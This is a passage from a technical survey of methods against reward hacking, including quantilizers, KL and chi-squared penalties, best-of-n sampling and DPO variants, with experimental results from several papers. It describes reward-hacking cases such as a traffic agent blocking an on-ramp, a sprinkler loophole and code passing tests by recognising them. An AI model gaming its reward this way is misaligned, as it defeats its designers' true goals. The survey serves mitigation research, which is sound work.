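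The theorem doesn't explain much of the success in Hopper either. Among the human runs, leaning forward was correlated with better hopping, so the runs with the most lean were also better than average on the true reward. The Hopper agents also violated a condition of the proof. Demonstrators could apply a force of only −1, 0 or 1 at each joint. The cloned networks predicted which of the three a demonstrator would choose, and the agent applied the expected value. It could therefore apply a force of 0.3, which no demonstrator did, and it never randomized. Strictly speaking, the agent's probability ratio is unbounded, whatever q is.

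Five seeds are also too few to learn much about rare disasters, which are the main reason to cap the ratio. And the experiments don't test Carey's claim that maximizing a weighted sum of reward and imitation can lead to unbounded losses, because none of his agents maximized such a sum. An agent with a KL penalty, or one trained with DQfD, might have done better or worse than the quantilizers in all three tasks.

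### Penalties in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues did test weighted sums. Their agents maximized the proxy reward minus λ times a measure of divergence from a base policy, in five environments where the proxy and true rewards correlate under that policy:

| Task | Base policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Imitates a standard model of human drivers | Average speed of all cars | Short commutes |
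| Pandemic | Imitates lockdown strategies, some of them used by real governments | Omits the political cost of decisions | Includes it |
| Glucose | Imitates a tuned insulin controller | Puts the price of insulin first | Patient's health risk |
| Language model | Pythia-1.4B, fine-tuned on demonstrations | A reward model with 70 million parameters | A reward model with 8 billion parameters |
| Tomato gridworld | Trained on the true reward, plus 10 percent random actions | Also pays for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered | Tomatoes watered |

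The researchers compared KL with chi-squared divergence, applying each to the agent's actions, the states it visited, or the combinations of state and action. Actions are easy to compare because the agent's policy and the base policy give their probabilities directly. To compare visits, the researchers trained a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the agent's visits from the base policy's, and estimated the probability ratio from its output. In the language-model task, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing visits, because each prompt gets a single answer.

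Here are the median true rewards over five seeds, at the best weight found for each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
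| KL, states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did far worse than its base policy. In the traffic task, the controlled car stopped permanently on the on-ramp. Cars on the highway no longer had to let anyone merge, so the average speed rose while the cars behind the stopped car waited indefinitely.

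In all four tasks where the two approaches differ, the best penalty on visits beat the best penalty on actions. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, penalties on actions gave essentially no improvement over the base policy. Some penalties on visits also did poorly, such as the chi-squared penalty on states alone, which did worse than both penalties on actions in the traffic task.

Chi-squared beat KL in 8 of the 13 like-for-like comparisons. It did better in every task when the penalty covered states and actions together, and in the language-model task. KL did better on actions in the pandemic, glucose and gridworld tasks, and on states in the traffic and pandemic tasks. The KL penalty on states also gave the best pandemic result. Many of these margins are small compared with the spread between seeds. The KL result for states in traffic is a median, and some of the runs failed; the standard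 deviation is 22.6. The large and consistent difference is in the gridworld, where chi-squared penalties on visits scored about 9.1 and KL penalties about 7.

The benefit of a penalty depended heavily on the task. The best penalty closed 84 percent of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward in the traffic task, 86 percent in the glucose task and only 21 percent in the pandemic task. In the gridworld, the policy trained with the best penalty beat the one trained on the true reward, so the latter's score isn't an upper limit on performance.

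### How much depends on the weight

A slightly too weak penalty failed abruptly in the traffic task, as a KL penalty did in the flawed-action example. With a chi-squared penalty on states and actions, the best weight was 0.00004. At half that weight, the median was still −1.35, but some runs collapsed. At a quarter, the median was −54, nearly as bad as with no penalty. Too large a weight only gives up some of the possible gain in this task, so a higher weight is the safer choice when the designer is unsure.

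In the language-model task, the chi-squared penalty was less sensitive than the KL penalty to the choice of weight. Of the nine weights tried for each, chi-squared beat the base model at five, which cover a hundredfold range, while KL beat it at only two. GPT-4o mini also compared the trained models' answers with the base model's. At the best weights, the chi-squared models won 52.8 percent of comparisons in the median run and just under 52 percent in the worst. The KL models won 51.5 percent in the median run but only 11.9 percent in the worst, where the model had learned to exploit the proxy. By this measure, even chi-squared improved very little on the base model.

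A larger penalty weight λ isn't always safer in practice. By the theorem that accompanies these experiments, an agent that exactly maximizes the penalized objective can't do worse than the base policy if λ is at least the standard deviation of the proxy reward. In the glucose task, Laidlaw and colleagues set λ equal to that standard deviation and applied the penalty to states and actions. The median true reward was −113, well below the base policy's −73. Since the theorem holds, either training failed to maximize the penalized objective or the discriminator gave a poor estimate of how far the agent's visits to states and actions differed from the base policy's.

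They also capped the penalty for any single step, because the discriminator's output sometimes exploded. In three of the tasks the cap was so high that it probably mattered little. In the pandemic task it was 0.1, close to the proxy reward's standard deviation of 0.08. A penalty with a low cap resembles the bounded imitation score, because a high enough proxy reward can outweigh it. Raising or lowering the caps tenfold made little difference to the results, so no agent seems to have exploited this in these tasks.

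### When no weight works

The table lists the weights that gave the highest true reward, which a designer couldn't measure. A suitable weight may not even exist. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested this in four gridworlds. For each of ten seeds, they trained a safe policy in a version of the task without the loophole, a hacking policy on the proxy, and an ideal policy on the true reward. They then looked for any λ at which the weighted sum, with the divergence measured from the safe policy, would rank the ideal policy above the other two.

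Write G for a policy's gain in proxy reward over the safe policy and d for its divergence from it. The ideal policy beats the safe one if λ is less than G_ideal/d_ideal. It beats the hacking policy if

G_ideal − λ d_ideal > G_hack − λ d_hack.

When the hack has the higher proxy reward, some λ satisfies both conditions only if

G_hack/d_hack < G_ideal/d_ideal.

So the hack must gain less proxy reward per unit of divergence than the ideal policy. Suppose the ideal policy gains 2 units of proxy reward at a divergence of 1, and the hack gains 10. If the hack's divergence is 9, any λ between 1 and 2 works. If the hack's divergence is 3, no λ works, because a penalty strong enough to rule out the hack also rules out the ideal policy.

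The table gives the percentage of seeds for which a suitable weight existed. The researchers turned each network's value estimates into two policies. The "soft" policy chose better actions with higher probability, and the "greedy" policy took the best action except for random moves 5 percent of the time.

| Policy and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
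|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, root chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Greedy, root chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Overall, a suitable weight existed in 42 of 160 cases. None existed in Rocks and Diamonds, where the agent should collect diamonds, worth 1 each per step, and avoid rocks, worth −1. A switch makes each rock appear to be worth 10. With errors that large, the hack probably gains far more proxy reward per unit of divergence than collecting diamonds can.

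This check is stricter than the one Laidlaw and colleagues used. They tested whether a penalized agent improved on its base policy, which it can do without reaching the ideal policy. Their base policy in the tomato gridworld had also learned from the true reward, so it was already close to good behaviour. But Opryshko and colleagues ranked only three policies and didn't train an agent on the weighted sum. Even in the cases that passed, training might have found a fourth policy that scores higher and behaves worse.

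Their own method filters the agent's experiences instead of using a penalty. Before the agent learns from a surprising experience, it simulates further training with and without that experience, and discards the experience if the resulting policy looks worse by the agent's current estimates. This did about as well as training on the true reward in all four gridworlds and in three simulated robot tasks. The safe data that the agent starts with may explain most of this success, since freezing the reward model learned from that data matched the ideal policy in five of the seven tasks. The researchers acknowledge that their method wouldn't have stopped the circling boat in CoastRunners, because an agent that has learned to value the points wouldn't judge a policy that collects more of them to be worse.

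### Training against the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, returned to the five environments with a way to choose the penalty without seeing the true reward. They assume only that the true reward has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy. Their agent then maximizes its gain under the worst reward that fits, which is

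r E_P[u] − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − E_P[u]²),

where u is the proxy reward in standard deviations from the base policy's average. This differs from the earlier objective in two ways. Multiplying the proxy gain by r makes the penalty relatively heavier, especially when the correlation is low. Subtracting E_P[u]² under the root removes the part of the divergence that the agent needs in order to raise the proxy. They tried several values of r and kept the one with the best worst-case return. It ranged from 0.3 in traffic to 0.9 in glucose.

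The new agents had better worst-case returns than those trained with the older penalty, and remained competitive on the actual true reward. The first result is partly due to the new method's design, since it maximizes the worst-case return. In a more independent test on the traffic and pandemic tasks, Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations. The new agents' returns had a higher average and a smaller spread over most of the range of correlations.

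They also found that agents trained with the older penalty still visited some states that the base policy never visits. The penalty is theoretically infinite in those states, but the discriminator had received too little training to detect them. Training it for longer greatly reduced these visits. Their worst-case figures leave out every run that reached such a state, and so exclude the losses that the worst-case proofs are about. They report the frequency of these visits separately.

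All of these penalties rely on a good base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) corrects the proxy reward instead, for cases where no good base policy is available. The algorithm trains an agent on the proxy, collects preferences between the agent's runs and those of a mediocre reference policy, and uses them to learn a correction to add to the proxy. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, it matched or beat every alternative tested, including learning a reward from preferences alone. The experiments simulated these preferences using the true reward, so real feedback would probably be less reliable.

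When the proxy and the judge rank two runs differently, the algorithm tends to lower the reward of the worse run instead of raising that of the better one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues justify this by observing that most cases in a well-known catalogue of reward hacking involve overly optimistic rewards. If they are right, many real errors may meet the condition that quantilizers need, which is that the proxy overrates actions but doesn't underrate them.

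## Evidence from language models

The simulated tasks barely tested quantilizers against weighted sums. Language models provide more evidence, because best-of-n sampling, a standard way of using a reward model, is close to a quantilizer. The other evidence concerns average quality, so it is of little use for judging the risk of rare disasters. Too much optimization against a reward model lowers quality, and in the best-known experiment a KL penalty had little effect beyond stopping the optimization earlier.

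### Best-of-n sampling as a near-quantilizer

Rank all possible answers by proxy reward, and let u be an answer's quantile, the share of the base distribution that scores below it. For a single draw from D, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a quantile below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ. The derivative of uⁿ is the density of the returned answer's quantile, and the density under D is 1, so the probability ratio is

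P(a)/D(a) = n u^(n−1).

The ratio approaches n for the highest-scoring answers and never exceeds n, so if hidden costs are never negative, the expected hidden cost is at most n × k. The ratio stays within this limit even when answers tie, because the sampler can only return an answer it has drawn, and the chance that at least one of n draws is the answer *a* is at most n × D(a).

Over the returned answers, log u averages −1/n, so averaging the ratio's logarithm gives

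KL(P‖D) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) explains that for real text this formula is an upper limit, but an almost exact one because any single answer is so improbable. It also gives n/(n + 1), the average quantile, as the chance that the returned answer outscores a fresh draw from the base model. According to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), this win rate is too high by at most (n − 1)δ/2 if no answer has a base probability above δ. For best-of-100 and answers no likelier than one in 10,000, the error is at most half a percentage point. It can be much larger for prompts with one-word answers.

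Here is best-of-10 beside a quantilizer with the same cap:

| | Best-of-10 | 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Largest probability ratio | 10 | 10 |
| Average quantile | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Share of answers from the top tenth | 65% | 100% |
| KL divergence | 1.40 nats | 2.30 nats |
| Average true reward in the flawed-action example | −0.9 | −0.5 |

Best-of-10 has a lower KL divergence than the quantilizer with the same worst-case hidden cost, but it selects less strongly. A quantilizer with a cap of only 5.5 reaches the same average quantile as best-of-10, and the matching cap for best-of-n is (n + 1)/2. In the flawed-action example, the best choice of n is 2, which gives an average true reward of about 4.7, compared with 5.5 for the best quantilizer and 4 for copying the demonstrators.

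The KL divergence of best-of-n from the base policy grows slowly with n, so it doesn't show how well the method limits rare actions. At n = 60,000 the divergence is about 10 nats. Another policy with the same divergence could take an action with a base probability of 10⁻¹² about 39 percent of the time, whereas best-of-60,000 takes it at most 6 times in 100 million.

### How the true score rises and falls

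A cap on the ratio doesn't stop quality from falling on average as n grows. Suppose that an answer's true reward equals its quantile u, except in the top 1 percent, where the answers have merely fooled the reward model and are worth nothing. Best-of-n then has an average true reward of

n/(n + 1) × 0.99^(n+1),

which is 0.49 for a single draw, 0.81 for n = 10, 0.36 for n = 100 and almost zero for n = 1,000. A quantilizer has the same problem. It averages 0.85 at q = 0.1 and zero at q = 0.01.

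In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label the higher-scoring answer in each of 100,000 pairs as the preferred one. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

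The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and a gold score of zero at the start, these formulas fitted the curves:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model. (This β is not the weight of the KL penalty.) Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

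These formulas imply that the gain in gold score from best-of-n sampling falls to zero at four times the KL divergence where the score peaks, and the gain from reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. If best-of-n peaked at n = 100, its gain would disappear only at about n = 5 million. Choosing n somewhat too high therefore lowers the gold score only a little on average.

Bigger proxy models and more comparisons both raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies predicted the gold model's preferences little better than chance. A larger language model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same.

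Independent noise in the proxy can't explain the decline if the noise and the gold score are both normally distributed, because selection would then keep raising the gold score. Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mainly because optimization moves the answers away from those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

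The gold model makes the experiment affordable but limits what it can show. Two reward models may share mistakes that a person would notice. The gold score is also an average over ordinary prompts, so one disastrous answer in a million would barely change it, even if the gold model gave that answer a low score.

### What the KL penalty contributed

Most of these reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. Adding one raised the model's proxy score at any given KL divergence but didn't measurably improve its gold score. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, so its effect on the gold score resembled that of stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

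If the result holds more generally, the penalty is useful only to a designer who knows roughly where true reward peaks. Finding that peak requires some measure of true reward, and a designer who has one could also stop training when true reward starts to fall.

The runs also show why KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial model than best-of-n did for the same improvement, because its changes accumulate over successive updates. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

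*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) contains evidence more favourable to the KL penalty. The experiments replaced the penalty with a bonus for random behaviour, which doesn't refer to a base model. With this bonus, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model consistently over-optimized rapidly at learning rates above 0.0000001, while training with a KL penalty remained stable at ten times that rate. Even with each update limited to a range as small as 0.0001, the model trained without the penalty kept drifting and eventually over-optimized.

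The two results are compatible. A penalty can make training much more stable without improving the best gold score at a given distance from the base. Stability matters in practice. In the language-model task of Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, training without a penalty ended far below the base model. But stability doesn't limit the hidden losses from rare answers. The silent teacher that Cohen and colleagues trained also stayed within its KL budget.

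### How much optimization the data can support

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) surveys later work and describes over-optimization as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. It also affects methods that train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, sometimes before one full pass through the data. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before. The formula for reinforcement learning may explain this. If its coefficients stay constant and the distances add up, splitting a fixed total distance d into k rounds raises the final score by βd log k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from ten to twenty.

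Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a given number of comparisons justifies moving from the base model. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. An agent that learns from M comparisons and has a KL budget of K nats can gain at most

σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

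where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with K is the earlier bound for normally distributed quantities. The other part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The agent knows nothing about the rest, so it can't do better than pick the best of those 2pM, and the best of many normal draws exceeds the average by roughly σ times the square root of twice the logarithm of their number.

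The sensible budget is therefore about log(pM). Ten times as much data raises it by only 2.3 nats, which allows about ten times as many draws in best-of-n sampling.

The researchers tested the dependence on M with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n sampling to 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 answers each. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3 percent for a curve in √M and 57.1 percent for a straight line in M.

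But log M without the square root explained 99.0 percent, so this experiment can't distinguish the two. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. √log M had a clearer advantage with larger proxies. Either way, returns to data fall quickly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40 percent.

Aouad and colleagues also reweighted the 8,192 answers by exp(U/β), as an ideal KL penalty would, and found the same pattern. They didn't train a policy by reinforcement learning, and they chose n by looking at the gold score, which a designer can't do.

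Their theorem also explains only part of over-optimization. It limits the gain but not how far the true reward can fall. The proof shows that an agent can come close to the limit with a proxy that equals the expected true reward given all the comparisons. Optimizing such a proxy can stop helping, but it can't do harm on average. The decline that Gao and his co-authors observed must therefore come from proxies that are systematically wrong about unfamiliar answers.

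### The measured tails of reward models

The theorems on heavy-tailed error make it important to know how often reward models give extreme scores. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso tested a small reward model based on Pythia 1.4B and a larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. They used the models to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by the 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model.

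The Pythia scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on text generated by Llama were both approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed. The Starling scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the results on Llama's text, because no designer would use random tokens as a base distribution.

Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method other researchers had developed to break chatbots' safeguards. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's ordinary texts. Using it for 1 percent of answers would raise the average score by only about 0.019. The paper prints 0.026, which doesn't match its own figures. The KL divergence would be the 13.35 nats mentioned earlier, and a designer could instead choose the best of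 about 1.7 million ordinary answers for the same divergence. Starling evidently had no easily found loophole that would make a tiny KL budget dangerous.

The measurements still leave the tails of the hidden cost uncertain. A search can miss sequences, and a sample of 16,000 texts has a 98 percent chance of missing an answer whose probability is one in a million. A more fundamental problem is that the researchers measured only U, while the hidden cost is U − V. A fluent answer containing fatal medical advice might have a U of 2 and a V of minus a million. The measured scores would then look normal even though the hidden cost had an enormous tail.

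Kwa and his co-authors mention that U can be light-tailed while V and the error are both heavy-tailed, but they consider this unusual. It is unusual if errors arise as independent noise, but seems much less so for rare disasters that a reward model doesn't recognize, because the very low true reward itself makes the error large. To measure that tail, someone would have to find the disastrous answers and judge them independently of the reward model.

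### A supervised loss as pessimism

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proves that adding a cloning loss to a reward can protect a language model from an inaccurate reward. The worst-case proofs are unfavorable to the same kind of mixture. The results differ because the reward model in the paper isn't fixed, and the cloning loss influences which reward model the system learns.

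Their method builds on direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO starts from the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

r(a) = β log(P(a)/D(a)) + β log Z.

The second term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers. The model's own probability ratios therefore serve as its reward model, and training adjusts them until they predict people's preferences.

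Comparisons leave much of a model's behavior undetermined. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain one comparison, in which a person preferred the first answer to the second. DPO's loss is as low as possible once the second answer has probability zero, however the remaining probability is split between the first answer and the third, which might be terrible. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred answer moves all the remaining probability to the first.

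The theory generalizes this example by imagining an adversary that picks the reward model r. The adversary wants a model that fits the comparisons but makes the agent look no better than a baseline B, such as the distribution of preferred answers in the data. The agent chooses P to maximize the lowest value that the adversary can achieve for

η (E_P[r] − E_B[r] − β KL(P‖D)) + L(r),

where L(r) measures how badly r fits the comparisons and η sets how much the adversary cares about the agent's reward.

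Under certain conditions, the adversary and the agent can move in the opposite order without changing the result. The agent then responds to a given r with the ideal KL-penalized policy P_r, and the bracket becomes β log Z − E_B[r]. Putting in DPO's formula for r turns this into

−β E_B[log P_r(a)] + a constant.

This is a cloning loss on the baseline's answers, so penalizing a reward model for predicting rewards that are too high is equivalent to training the language model to imitate B, with weight ηβ.

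With N comparisons and suitable weights, Liu and colleagues prove that the agent's true reward falls short of any chosen competitor's by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√N. The guarantee depends on these assumptions:

- The set of candidate reward models contains the true reward, and all of them give rewards between 0 and R.
- The comparisons cover the competitor's behaviour, so a reward model that is accurate on the data can't be badly wrong about the competitor.
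- The set of reward models is convex or nearly so, which means that it contains averages of its members. The change of order requires this.

The first assumption rules out the unbounded losses of the worst-case proofs, because no answer can have a hidden loss above R. The bound contains the factor (1 + e^R)², which is about 14 when R is 1 and about 22,000 when R is 5. In the flawed-action example, R would have to be at least a million, which would make the bound too loose to guarantee anything at any realistic number of comparisons.

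The data need to cover a good competitor, but not every bad answer the agent might give. The agent avoids bad answers outside the data because the adversary can assign them a low reward without fitting the comparisons any worse. In the worst-case example, the flawed action's proxy reward was fixed at 100, so imitation could not lower it. The reward is also fixed when a designer trains a reward model, freezes it and then adds a cloning loss, so the theorem doesn't apply there.

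The combined loss consistently did better than DPO alone in experiments that repeated the training of two released chat models, Zephyr-7b-beta and Zephyr-7b-gemma. It also greatly reduced a common side effect of DPO, in which the model becomes less likely to write even the answers people preferred.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

The convexity assumption is a serious limitation, because ordinary language models don't satisfy it. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show that DPO with a supervised loss can fail without it. They construct a case with four actions, here with 1,000 comparisons:

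| Action | Base probability | First candidate reward | Second candidate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare A | 0.05% | 1 | 0 |
| Rare B | 0.05% | 0 | 1 |
| Poor | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |

Each comparison uses two draws from the base distribution, so there is a 14 percent chance that neither rare action appears in the data. In that case, both candidate rewards fit the comparisons equally well, and the learner may choose the second when the first is true. The cloning loss is also the same for both candidates, because the rare actions have the same base probability. If the learner could also consider the average of the two candidates, which gives each rare action only 0.5, the cloning loss would be lowest for that average.

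The remedy is a small change to DPO, which the researchers call chi-squared preference optimization. It replaces the logarithm of the ratio w = P(a)/D(a) with w + log w, and clips the resulting reward differences to a fixed range. This amounts to penalizing the chi-squared and KL divergences together. Here is what the two penalties do in the example if the learner has settled on the wrong reward:

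| β | Penalty | Probability of the worthless rare action | Probability of the safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | KL | 13% | 87% |
| 0.1 | Chi-squared and KL | 0.3% | 96% |
| 0.05 | KL | 96% | 4% |
| 0.05 | Chi-squared and KL | 0.5% | 99% |

Halving β nearly ruins the policy trained with only a KL penalty but barely affects the one whose penalty includes the chi-squared divergence. The largest ratio can grow exponentially with 1/β under the KL penalty alone, but only in proportion to 1/β when the chi-squared divergence is included.

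The guarantee for this method needs no convexity. With n comparisons, the shortfall against a competitor with chi-squared divergence χ² is at most proportional to

√((1 + χ²)/n).

The proof applies the earlier Cauchy–Schwarz argument to the reward model's error and doesn't require the data to cover every policy the learner might consider.

The method still requires bounded rewards, and its bound also grows exponentially with R. The model must be able to represent the ideal policy, and people's preferences must follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer to another is a fixed S-shaped function of the difference in their rewards. The best β depends on the competitor's true reward and divergence, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose β from data.

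### Pessimism when the model answers

A designer can also apply a chi-squared penalty after training, while the model answers. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Huang and colleagues treat the reward model as given and measure its quality by ε, its root-mean-square error under the base distribution. They prove that every method has cases in which its shortfall against some competitor is at least

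¼ √(C ε²),

where C, which must be at least 16, limits the competitor's average probability ratio. Best-of-100 has an average ratio of about 50. If ε is 0.1, a method competing with a policy that selective can therefore fall short by about 0.18, on a scale where rewards range from 0 to at least 1. More computation doesn't reduce this limit.

Best-of-n can achieve the best possible guarantee if n is well chosen and the base model gives enough probability to all the competitor's answers. When n is too large, it provably over-optimizes. The paper's alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, draws answers from the base model and accepts each with a probability that depends on its proxy reward, so that accepted answers approximately follow the ideal chi-squared-penalized distribution. Extra draws make the approximation more accurate without making the selection stricter.

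On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, but the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism didn't fall. Its proxy reward stopped increasing at a level that depended on the penalty weight. This helps a designer who can't measure true reward well enough to choose n, though they must still choose the weight.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) imitates a KL penalty in a similar way. It draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(U/λ). For rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence from the ideal KL-penalized policy is at most

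sinh²(1/(2λ))/n.

At λ = 1 and n = 10, the bound is about 0.03 nats. At λ = 0.1, bringing it down to one nat takes about 5,500 draws. The inaccuracy at small n is partly an advantage for safety, because a soft best-of-n sampler can return only answers it has drawn. It therefore keeps the cap of n however small λ is, unlike the ideal policy.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which selecting more strongly for an imperfect proxy must eventually lower the true reward. One of its two proposals, Best-of-Poisson, picks the number of draws from a Poisson distribution. When rewards are uniformly distributed, the resulting policy is almost identical to the ideal KL-penalized policy. The largest factor by which any output's probability increases is then at most the average number of draws.

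The other proposal, HedgeTune, searches for the setting, such as the value of n, that gives the highest true reward. In the paper's experiments, this kind of hedging significantly outperformed ordinary best-of-n sampling with little extra computation. Finding the best setting requires information about how true reward changes with proxy reward. In the earlier example, where the top 1 percent of answers were worthless, a designer could find the best n, about 10, only if someone judged answers from that top 1 percent.

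### What training recipes do now

Current training recipes depend on where the reward comes from. When the reward is a learned model of human preferences, the KL penalty is still normal, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as the typical choice.

Researchers training models to reason have started to drop the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two large-scale examples from 2025. Hu and colleagues used ordinary PPO with rule-based rewards and no KL penalty, and found that reasoning performance still improved with scale. In their DAPO recipe, Yu and colleagues removed the penalty from a method that compares several answers to the same prompt. They argued that training needn't suppress a large divergence from the initial model if it supports better reasoning.

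Both choices make sense for tasks with checkable answers. If a base model solves a problem one time in a thousand and its designers want it to succeed every time, the trained model needs a probability ratio of at least 1,000 relative to the base model, and a KL divergence of at least 6.9 nats, on that problem alone. A rule that checks the final answer also leaves less room for error than a learned reward model, but it still leaves some. A program can pass its tests by recognizing them, and a correct number can follow from a wrong argument. A recipe without a KL term doesn't limit the probability ratio for such errors relative to the base model. PPO's per-token limits don't either, because they reset with every batch.

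The same paper argues that a KL penalty doesn't fix a wrong reward, since the agent still maximizes that reward, only over a smaller set of policies. It favors correcting the reward instead, which is reasonable if the designer knows enough about the error to correct it. A limit on the probability ratio is most useful for errors that nobody has identified. Aouad and his co-authors still describe a limit on divergence as the consensus recipe against over-optimization, so researchers disagree about how broadly to move away from KL penalties.

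Published training recipes mix supervised and reward-based losses for several reasons. InstructGPT's developers added a loss on pretraining text to preserve general abilities. Liu, Lu and their co-authors added a loss on preferred answers to counter over-optimization, and cite two other groups that used similar losses in 2024. According to Huang, Block and their co-authors, developers also use best-of-n sampling and similar methods throughout the later training of leading models.

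These published examples don't show how developers train today's leading commercial models. An outsider would need to know whether the final reinforcement learning stage includes a KL penalty, how heavily it is weighted, which model serves as the base, and how far the finished model has moved from that base. Without that last figure, nobody outside the company can calculate any of the limits on hidden cost for a deployed model.
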